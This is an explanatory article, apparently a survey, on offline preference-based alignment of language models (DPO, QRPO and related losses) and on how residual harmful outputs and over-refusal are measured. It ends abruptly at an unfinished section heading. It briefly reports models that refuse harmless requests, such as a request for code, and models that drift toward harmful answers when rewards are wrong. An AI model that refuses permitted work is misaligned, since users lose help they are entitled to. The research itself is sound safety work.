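# Harmful outputs that remain after offline reward-guided alignment of language models

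## How language models are aligned from fixed preference and reward data

Offline alignment changes a language model's behaviour by training it on a fixed set of responses already judged for quality, either by a preference between two responses to the same prompt or by a numerical score. The model generates no new responses during this training. In online alignment, the main alternative, the current model keeps generating responses during training, and a person or a scoring program rates them. Developers use both approaches to make chatbots more helpful and to make them decline dangerous requests. A model aligned offline still gives harmful answers to some prompts, partly because of the mathematics of the training and partly because of the data.

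### The model before alignment

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the notation of Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

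$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The software normally samples a response from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Alignment shifts probability from some responses to others.

Most of that shifting happens after two earlier stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and acquires knowledge from a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good responses, written by people or stronger models, and raises the probability of those responses token by token. The fine-tuned model can follow instructions, but it has been trained only to imitate examples, with none showing what to avoid. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of it, called the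 reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Alignment starts from the same parameters and penalizes the model for drifting from that copy.

### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one themselves. A preference pair records such a choice: one prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To turn choices into something a model can learn from, most methods borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

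$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a preference pair does not indicate whether both responses were good or both were bad.

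A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers commonly build one by adding a layer to the fine-tuned language model so that it outputs a single number. They then fit it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. This loss is small when the model scores the chosen responses $y_w$ well above the rejected responses $y_l$.

### Reward minus a penalty

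With a reward in hand, the aim of alignment fits on one line. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take it over from earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) \; - \; \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. Beta ($\beta$) sets the weight of this penalty. The objective includes the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data,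 and because a model trained only to maximize reward can end up giving the same few high-scoring answers to every prompt.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the online method that most comparisons use, pursues this objective directly. It samples responses from the current model, scores them, adjusts the parameters and samples again. Offline methods take advantage of the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

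$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The partition function, $Z(x)$, rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and one has a reward 0.2 higher. With beta at 0.1, the best possible model makes the higher-reward response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. With beta at 0.02, the factor is about 22,000.

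$Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over every response the model could give. The main offline methods differ largely in how they get around this problem.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes $Z(x)$ cancel. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

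This expression then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of each reward. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, both of them contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the term disappears. What remains is the probability of a human preference written purely in terms of two language models. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown $\pi^*$ stood, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable:

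$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big( \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l) \big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, a score based on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, so no separate reward model is needed.

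Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The model then gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected response about a twentieth of its reference probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, when the model is identical to the reference, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. The large change in the two probabilities has therefore reduced the loss only moderately. With beta at 0.01, the same log-ratios would give a loss of 0.67, and training would go on to move the model much further from the reference.

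Each correction is weighted by how badly the model orders the pair. In the example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start of training. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen response would be less likely than before training.

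*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a single formula for DPO and several similar methods, which applies a function $f$ to the difference $z$ between the implicit rewards. For DPO, $f(z)$ is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses $\max(0, 1-z)$, and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses $(z-1)^2$. The pair above, with $z$ at 0.5, has a loss of 0.5 under SLiC and 0.25 under IPO. Under SLiC, a pair stops affecting training once $z$ reaches 1, while IPO pushes $z$ back down if it exceeds 1. DPO's loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

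The original method was to sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, have people choose between them, and train on their choices. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets instead, with responses written by another model. In that case, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

### Learning from scores instead of pairs

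Preference pairs are expensive to collect. Richemond and colleagues point out that they usually come from paid raters, whereas ordinary users give many more thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on single answers. They add that comparisons get harder as models improve, because both answers are strong. A reward model can also score any response by itself. Several methods therefore learn from individual responses, each with its own numerical score.

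The simplest methods make small changes to supervised fine-tuning. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model, used it to score about 100,000 existing responses, and rescaled the scores to an average of zero. They then used the scored responses to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways.

- Filtering trains only on responses whose score exceeds a threshold, here zero. The loss for those is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the rest have no effect.
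- Reward-weighted regression, which Hu and colleagues take from a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal, keeps every response but multiplies its loss by $\exp(R/T)$, where $R$ is the score and $T$ a constant that Hu and colleagues set to 5. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so the weights ran only from about 0.6 to 1.6, and poor answers still counted for a good deal.
- Reward-conditioned training, which the paper calls conditional alignment, writes the score into the prompt. The model learns what answers with a low score look like as well as those with a high one, and the user's software then always requests a high score, in this case 5.0.

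None of these three losses contains a reference model, so only the initialization and the short training keep the result close to the starting model. Hu and colleagues had people rank answers to 160 prompts for helpfulness. Reward-conditioned training and PPO ranked about equally at the top, followed in order by filtering, plain fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression. GPT-4's scores also put the first two at the top (7.06 for reward-conditioned training, 7.02 for PPO) but placed plain fine-tuning above filtering. With so few prompts, the order in the middle is not very reliable.

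A more principled approach trains the model to match the exact solution for each single response. This requires $\log Z(x)$, which no longer cancels because there is no second response to subtract. Richemond and colleagues' Direct Reward Optimisation trains a second network alongside the language model to estimate this term. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an earlier method for thumbs-up data, assumes that $Z$ is the same for all prompts in a batch.

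Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that $Z$ becomes known. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, first show why estimating $Z$ from samples is hopeless: if rewards follow a bell curve and beta is 0.1, a usable estimate takes around $10^{40}$ samples, because rare, very high rewards dominate the sum. They then replace each raw score by its rank among answers from the reference model. Whatever the raw scores look like, the ranks of the reference model's own answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for an even spread $Z$ has a simple formula. The loss is

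$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big( R_q(x,y) - \beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y) + \log Z_q\big) \Big)^{2}, \qquad Z_q = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is again the log-ratio and $R_q$ is the rank. To compute the rank, the developer samples some answers to the prompt from the reference model before training and scores them. Ten is a practical number, and the one in *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model that uses QRPO. Suppose the ten scores are 1.2, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 3.4, 4.0, 4.4, 5.2, 6.1 and 7.5. A training answer that scores 5.5 does at least as well as eight of them, so its rank is 0.8. An answer that scores 7.6 has rank 1.0, and so does one that scores 50.

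When $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta \log Z_q$ acts as a threshold of about 0.77. The loss is zero when the log-ratio equals $(\text{rank} - 0.77)/\beta$, so each rank has its own target log-ratio.

| Reference answers that score no higher, out of ten | Rank | Target log-ratio | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | +2.3 | 10 times |
| 9 | 0.9 | +1.3 | 3.7 times |
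| 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 0.7 | −0.7 | one half |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.7 | one fifteenth |
| 2 | 0.2 | −5.7 | one three-hundredth |

QRPO makes an answer more likely only if it beats roughly 77% of the reference model's own answers. At a beta of 0.01, that threshold rises to 95%. Unlike DPO, QRPO gives every response a target probability at which training stops pushing it, and a good answer's target is above its old probability whatever happens to the bad ones. But the ranking is relative to the reference model, so a poor answer still gets 1.0 if the reference model's ten attempts were worse.

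Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and kept the best of each. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, QRPO's length-corrected win rate was 50.6%, compared with 47.7% for DPO, on one dataset and 49.8%, compared with 39.4%, on another. With a Mistral model, QRPO led DPO by 44.4% to 42.1% on the first dataset and tied with it on the second.

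### From offline to online

All these losses can be used with responses from any source, so the loss and the data can be chosen separately. The responses can differ to varying degrees from what the model being trained would generate.

Alignment methods differ in how close their training responses are to what the model itself would write. The furthest are fixed responses from other models or from people, which the model might never have written. Fixed responses that the developer samples once from the model before alignment are somewhat closer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this second kind "off-policy" data and reserve "offline" for the first, but both count as offline alignment here because sampling ends before training begins. Iterative methods come closer still: the developer trains offline, samples fresh responses from the improved model, and trains again. Matrenok and colleagues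 cite Meta's Llama 3 models, which went through several rounds of DPO with beta at 0.1 and an updated reference model each time. Fully online training, as in PPO, samples new responses at every step.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe much of this scale with a single number, $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the model that writes the responses. It ranges from $s = 1$ for online training to $s = \infty$ for offline training, where the starting model writes all the responses. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at several settings. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 27.3% before training to 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with an update every ten steps and 83.1% fully online. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 47.4% before training, 53.7% offline, 58.9% with an update every hundred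 steps and 58.7% online. Most of the benefit of online training therefore came from refreshing the responses occasionally, at least for helpfulness and mathematics; the gap in safety is a separate question. The offline runs also used the model's own responses, so the difference cannot come from a mismatch with another model's style.

If the solution of one round becomes the reference model for the next, the exponential factors multiply, so in theory $N$ rounds at a given beta have the same ideal outcome as a single round at beta divided by $N$. For example, five rounds at 0.1 match one round at 0.02. Matrenok and colleagues still prefer multiple rounds. In their experiments, single runs with a very small beta gave the best scores on a narrow chat task but often improved quickly and then degraded sharply. They attribute the degradation to probability drifting to responses that the data did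 not cover. Sampling new responses between rounds shows where that probability has moved.

### Why developers train offline, and which models do

The most obvious reason to align a model offline is that it takes less computation. PPO usually runs four networks at once: the model in training, a second network that predicts its future reward, the reward model and the reference model. Hu and colleagues needed twelve eight-GPU servers for this and four for their offline methods, and they put the total computation of the offline methods at about 9% of PPO's. Generating text is the slow part, and offline methods do it before training or not at all. The developer can also reuse the same scored responses across runs. QRPO saves less because it requires generating and scoring the reference answers, but one to three per prompt were enough on data from a stronger model.

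PPO can also be unstable. Its results depend on many settings, including the learning rate, the penalty and even the random seed, and a bad combination can make the model collapse. Training with an offline loss behaves much like supervised fine-tuning and uses software that is about as simple, but it can still go wrong. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run that lowered the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The developers had to switch off the mechanism that balances work between those parts.

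In current models, offline alignment tends to be one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, puts DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each of the 200,000 preference pairs for its reasoning model takes the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. The idea is that a model learns more from the contrast in quality than from the good response alone, and further fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses had made the model worse. The DPO stage is meant to improve reasoning more than conduct. Instella-MoE reuses a preference set from the same project. *Thomson* (2026) describes two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning, with no separate supervised stage, because plain fine-tuning had quickly eroded the model's general abilities.

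Other developers have moved towards online methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO, with two fresh answers per example and a reward model to rank them, matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did. In the Swiss project's second generation, *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) aligned the 8-billion-parameter model with online DPO alone, but the same recipe made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle. They therefore began the larger model's alignment with offline DPO on 245,898 pairs of responses. A pool of 24 models wrote the responses, another model scored them, and the best and worst for each prompt became the chosen and rejected responses. The online stage then took less than 12 hours on 144 computing nodes.

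## What counts as a residual harmful output

The residual harm rate of an aligned model is the share of its responses, on a stated set of prompts, that a stated judge marks as harmful. In symbols,

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the aligned model, and $J$ is the judge, a person or a model that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose a test has three prompts, and the model answers them harmfully 10%, 0% and 50% of the time. The model's residual harm rate on this test is the average, 20%. Most tests estimate this rate by sampling one answer per prompt.

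*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rates in a similar way. It also distinguishes the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the developer's usage policy, from the judge $J$, which is an imperfect substitute for it.

### How prompts, sampling and judge change the rate

A small change in wording can affect how often a model fulfills unsafe requests. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, gave models 440 unsafe requests, and Mistral-7B-Instruct fulfilled 67% of them when they were phrased as commands and 54% when they were phrased as questions.

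The measured harm rate also depends on the settings under which the model generates its answers. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports harm rates of 0%, 1.8% and 5.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo under three system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Counting a prompt as a failure if any one of many sampled answers is harmful gives a far higher figure, but this measures a different quantity from $H$.

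The choice of judge can affect the measured rate of harmful outputs more than anything else. Qi and colleagues also used several judges on the same answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo they had deliberately made harmful. Perspective API, a tool that detects toxic language, flagged 1.5% of the answers, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10%. A search for missing refusal phrases flagged 77%, and GPT-4, given the usage policy, flagged 89%. The first two tools mainly detect abusive or explicit text, so they miss malware in a politely worded answer.

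The rate also splits into parts. If each prompt belongs to one group $g$, then

$$H = \sum_g w_g\, h_g$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the prompts and $h_g$ is the harm rate within it. Take an invented model that answers harmfully 0.1% of the time on ordinary requests, 2% on borderline ones and 20% on plainly dangerous ones. If 90% of its users' prompts are ordinary, 8% borderline and 2% dangerous, its rate is 0.09% + 0.16% + 0.40%, or 0.65%. A test with equal numbers from each group would give 7.4%, and a test with only dangerous prompts 20%.

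### Which topics a test includes

Safety benchmarks set the shares $w_g$ through their lists of harmful topics. To build SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues merged the lists of ten earlier datasets and kept adding or splitting categories until every prompt fit one. The earlier datasets covered some topics much more than others, with nearly three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories.

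| Domain | Categories | Share of prompts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 11% | insults, threats, defamation |
| Assistance with crimes or torts | 19 | 43% | fraud, self-harm, malware |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 34% | adult content, fake news, political persuasion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 11% | medical, legal and financial advice |

Developers broadly agree on the first two domains and disagree on the others. Across 56 models, the average share of requests fulfilled was only 9% to 11% for harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult content, which OpenAI's published rules allow, but Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all of them. A model that refused everything in the first two domains and fulfilled everything in the other two would score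 45%, even though some developers would see little wrong with its behavior. Reporting rates by category lets readers leave out the topics they consider acceptable.

Other studies define harmful output differently. Qi and colleagues took eleven categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, with 30 prompts in each. They left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models answered most such requests despite the policy. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) paid raters to check each answer against 14 kinds of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk of any kind.

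### Over-refusal and other neighbouring problems

A model that refused every request would have a residual harm rate of zero but would be useless. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and measuring it takes different prompts. XSTest, one of the earlier benchmarks that Xie and colleagues review, combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

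Reducing harmful outputs often increases over-refusal, and vice versa. When Xu and colleagues removed all training pairs whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe, their PPO model often declined to answer questions at all. But a single model can have both faults. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), a model trained with DPO on a plain mixture of helpfulness and safety data refused a harmless request for code but produced harmful content for another prompt. A test therefore needs to report both the harm rate and the over-refusal rate, because neither can be inferred from the other.

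Factual errors are also distinct from harmful outputs, since a wrong date for a battle normally harms nobody and accurate instructions for a poison can kill. Error and harm overlap when someone acts on bad advice. SORRY-Bench includes medical and financial advice for this reason, but its judge checks only whether the model gave the advice, so it penalizes correct and incorrect advice equally.

A correct answer can also do harm in the wrong setting. Advice about adult dating apps is legal and may be sound, but a homework tutor for children should not give it. The residual harm rate includes such cases only if the test prompts describe the setting and the judge considers it.

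Residual harmful outputs are those the aligned model produces before anyone alters it. Harmful outputs that appear only after retraining don't count, because retraining changes the parameters and produces a different model. For example, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions, and its harm rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through the data.

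### Hard cases

Under Xie and colleagues' rule, a response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the unsafe request. If a user asks how to make a dangerous substance, a response that gives half of the steps therefore counts. This is the more cautious convention, since the user can ask for the rest. A response that refuses, apologises or gives an ethical warning still counts as fulfilment if it also provides the key fact or other useful content. A response that begins by agreeing but offers nothing usable counts as a refusal.

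Harmful outputs are harder to identify in fiction. A scene of domestic abuse in a novel may be disturbing without helping anyone to abuse a partner, and a reasonable judge would normally accept it. A working recipe for explosives is just as useful when a fictional character recites it. Sexual content about children is harmful however it is framed. Benchmarks can be stricter. SORRY-Bench, for example, has a category for explicit content that is not sexual, including a gory transformation scene.

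To decide whether an answer is harmful, a judge needs to read the prompt too. A medical dose, for example, may be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. If the user mentions liver disease and the answer gives a dose suited only to a healthy adult, the judge can mark it as harmful. If the user gives no information about the patient, the judge can check only whether the answer includes the usual limits and exceptions. Qi and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks about leaving a one-year-old at home alone for a few hours. A reply that a few hours are fine would look harmless to a judge who hadn't read the question.

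Many questions have both lawful and harmful uses. A question about how locks open could come from a locksmith, a person locked out of a flat or a burglar. No judge can tell the purpose from the text, so a written policy has to set how much detail is acceptable. Test sets often lack such a policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another group's study, including a request to explain the subscription model of adult websites. For the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A test that treats every answer to such prompts as harmful counts some acceptable answers in its harm rate.

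### Four ways of keeping score

The experiments on offline alignment mostly use one of four measures. The first comes from a cost model, which is like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Dai and colleagues trained theirs on pairs in which raters had picked the more harmful response, and on a separate harmful-or-harmless label for each response. The labels enter the loss as

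$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x,y)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. The safety rate is the share of responses at or below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) use the same cutoff.

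Dai and colleagues' combined cost model uses the sign of the cost to classify a response as harmful or harmless, and it was right for about 86% of test responses. One weakness is that training mostly teaches the model to rank responses, because six responses to a prompt yield 15 pairs but only six labels. Even when both responses in a pair are harmless, one must get the higher cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that such models penalize harmless responses for containing words like "lock picking" or "unethical", whatever the context.

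A second measure is the refusal rate, usually computed with a classifier that sorts responses into refusals and fulfilments. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on human labels to do this. Its agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for a search for stock refusal phrases. Both methods detect compliance, which is the same as harm only if every prompt in the test should be refused.

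The third measure counts only the worst answers. In Qi and colleagues' rubric, GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 (a proper refusal) to 5 (complete fulfilment of the prohibited request), and the harm rate is the share of answers that score 5. An answer that contains clearly prohibited content but does not fully deliver what the user wanted scores 4, so it does not count towards the harm rate.

Severity-weighted scores, the fourth kind, average rubric scores or costs instead of counting answers above a threshold. They can rank models differently from a simple count. In Xu and colleagues' tests, PPO had a lower mean cost than four rounds of iterative DPO (−12.08 against −11.07), but iterative DPO had the higher safety rate (99.9% against 99.5%). Zhang and colleagues account for severity in their training labels by ranking a fully detailed harmful answer below one that is too vague to use.

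Ten invented answers, each to a different prompt from a safety test, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Answer | Cost | Refusal classifier | Harm score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | −8 | refusal | 1 |
| Plain refusal | −7 | refusal | 1 |
| Refusal with a warning about lock picking | +1 | refusal | 1 |
| Refusal with general safety information | −3 | refusal | 2 |
| Explanation of a tenant's legal rights | −5 | fulfilment | 2 |
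| Tips on adult dating apps | −4 | fulfilment | 2 |
| Fictional scene of domestic abuse | +4 | fulfilment | 3 |
| Apology, then the key fact | +2 | fulfilment | 4 |
| Half the steps of a dangerous process | +3 | fulfilment | 4 |
| Complete dangerous instructions | +9 | fulfilment | 5 |

Half of the answers have a positive cost and so count as harmful. The classifier labels 40% of the answers as refusals, so the other 60% would count as harmful. The mean harm score is 2.5, and 10% of the answers score 5. The mean cost is −0.8, which would count as harmless on average. A person who counted only real help with something dangerous would mark the last three answers, or 30%.

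Real models show gaps as wide as these. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned Mistral-7B with DPO on several datasets and tested each version on 100 prompts. One version gave no recognizable refusal phrase in 89% of its answers, but GPT-4o gave only 3% of them a harmfulness score of 5, and the mean score was 1.15. Another version gave no such phrase in 14% of its answers, but 4% scored 5 and the mean was 1.33. The second version looks far safer by the phrase search but slightly less safe by the other two measures.

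### Why rates from different papers do not form a ranking

Xie and colleagues compare their results with published scores from other benchmarks, including HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. Each figure below is the share of responses that were unsafe.

| Model | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 11% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 32% | 20% | 54% |
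| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 67% | 46% | 20% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks about as safe as Llama 2 on SORRY-Bench but eleven times worse on HarmBench. Vicuna looks much safer than Mistral on two of the benchmarks but much less safe on the third. The broad pattern is more stable, with Llama 2 near the safe end on all three, but Xie and colleagues warn strongly against comparing scores across benchmarks, which differ in their prompts, system prompts, sampling settings and definitions of harm.

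Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. Published rates for models aligned offline run from under 1% to over 40%, and much of that spread may come from differences between the tests. A comparison within one paper that uses the same prompts, sampling and judge for every model is much sounder. It can still mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

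## How much harm the training objective itself allows

The training objective itself could cause some of the harm that safety tests find. The best possible model for the usual objective reweights the reference model's responses by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, which is never zero for a finite reward $r$, so any harmful response that the reference model can give keeps some probability. At the settings developers normally use, though, the probability of a harmful response is tiny.

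### The harm rate of an ideal model

Suppose a prompt has only two kinds of answer, safe and harmful, and all answers of one kind earn the same reward. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that are harmful, and $G$ the reward of a safe answer minus the reward of a harmful one. The ideal model's harm rate on this prompt is

$$p^* = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{G/\beta}}$$

For a reference model that answers harmfully 40% of the time, the formula gives these rates:

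| Reward gap in favour of the safe answer | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.2% | about 1 in 700 million |
| 0.5 | 29% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 52% | 64% | 99% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 means that raters prefer the safe answer 88% of the time. With beta at 0.1, a gap of only 0.42, at which raters prefer the safe answer 60% of the time, is enough to bring the ideal harm rate down to 1%. But if raters prefer the harmful answer 62% of the time, a gap of −0.5, the ideal model at the same beta almost always gives harmful answers.

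A low beta therefore helps only where the rewards are right. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers is a kind of harmful answer that the reward model mistakenly scores 1 point above the safe ones, while all other harmful answers still score 2 points below the safe ones. At beta 1, the ideal model's harm rate stays at 8.3%. At beta 0.1, the misjudged kind alone makes up 79% of the ideal model's answers.

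Meta used a beta of 0.1 for Llama 3, and the safety experiments below use 0.1 or 0.01. At these values, the soft penalty accounts for almost none of the harm found in tests. Wrong rewards can account for much more, as can the model's failure to learn correct ones.

The rank-based rewards of Quantile Reward Policy Optimization are a partial exception. They can leave a lot of harm on prompts that the reference model nearly always answers harmfully, even if the scores contain no errors and every safe answer outranks every harmful one, because the best harmful answers rank just below the worst safe ones. If the reference model answers harmfully with probability $p$, the ideal harm rate is $(e^{p/\beta}-1)/(e^{1/\beta}-1)$. At a beta of 0.1, this is 0.24% when $p$ is 40%, 37% when $p$ is 90%, and 90% when $p$ is 99%. Lowering beta to 0.01 almost eliminates harm when $p$ is 90% but still leaves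 a harm rate of 37% when $p$ is 99%.

### Limits on the average cost

Other objectives make safety a separate requirement instead of one ingredient of the reward. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize the average reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at zero or below. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead:

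$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big(c(x,y)\big) + d \le 0$$

The constant $d$ lets the developer require an average cost below zero. Training maximizes the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the developer doesn't have to set the balance between reward and cost in advance. Safe RLHF does this online, with PPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) aims to meet the same limit with DPO, after relabelling the preference pairs by a score that combines reward and cost.

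A limit on average cost still allows harmful answers. If 90% of a model's answers are harmless with a cost of −5 and 10% are harmful with a cost of +9, the average is −3.6, which is within a limit of zero. A model can also lower its average cost by making its harmless answers more cautious, without giving fewer harmful ones.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this pattern in *SafeDPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF and, separately, with their own method, SafeDPO. Safe RLHF had a lower average cost (−11.8 against −7.7), but 8.8% of its answers had a positive cost, compared with 4% for SafeDPO. The cost model used for this comparison was nearly identical to the one used in Safe RLHF training, which probably made Safe RLHF's average look better than it was. Human raters judged 6.8% of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, down from 57% before alignment,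 and 49.7% helpful, down from 86.8%.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF, starting from Alpaca-7B. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. The first round left obvious gaps in the model's safety. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the released models how to plagiarize without getting caught. The first-round model listed more than twenty ways, and the second- and third-round models declined.

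*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Rare but severe outputs

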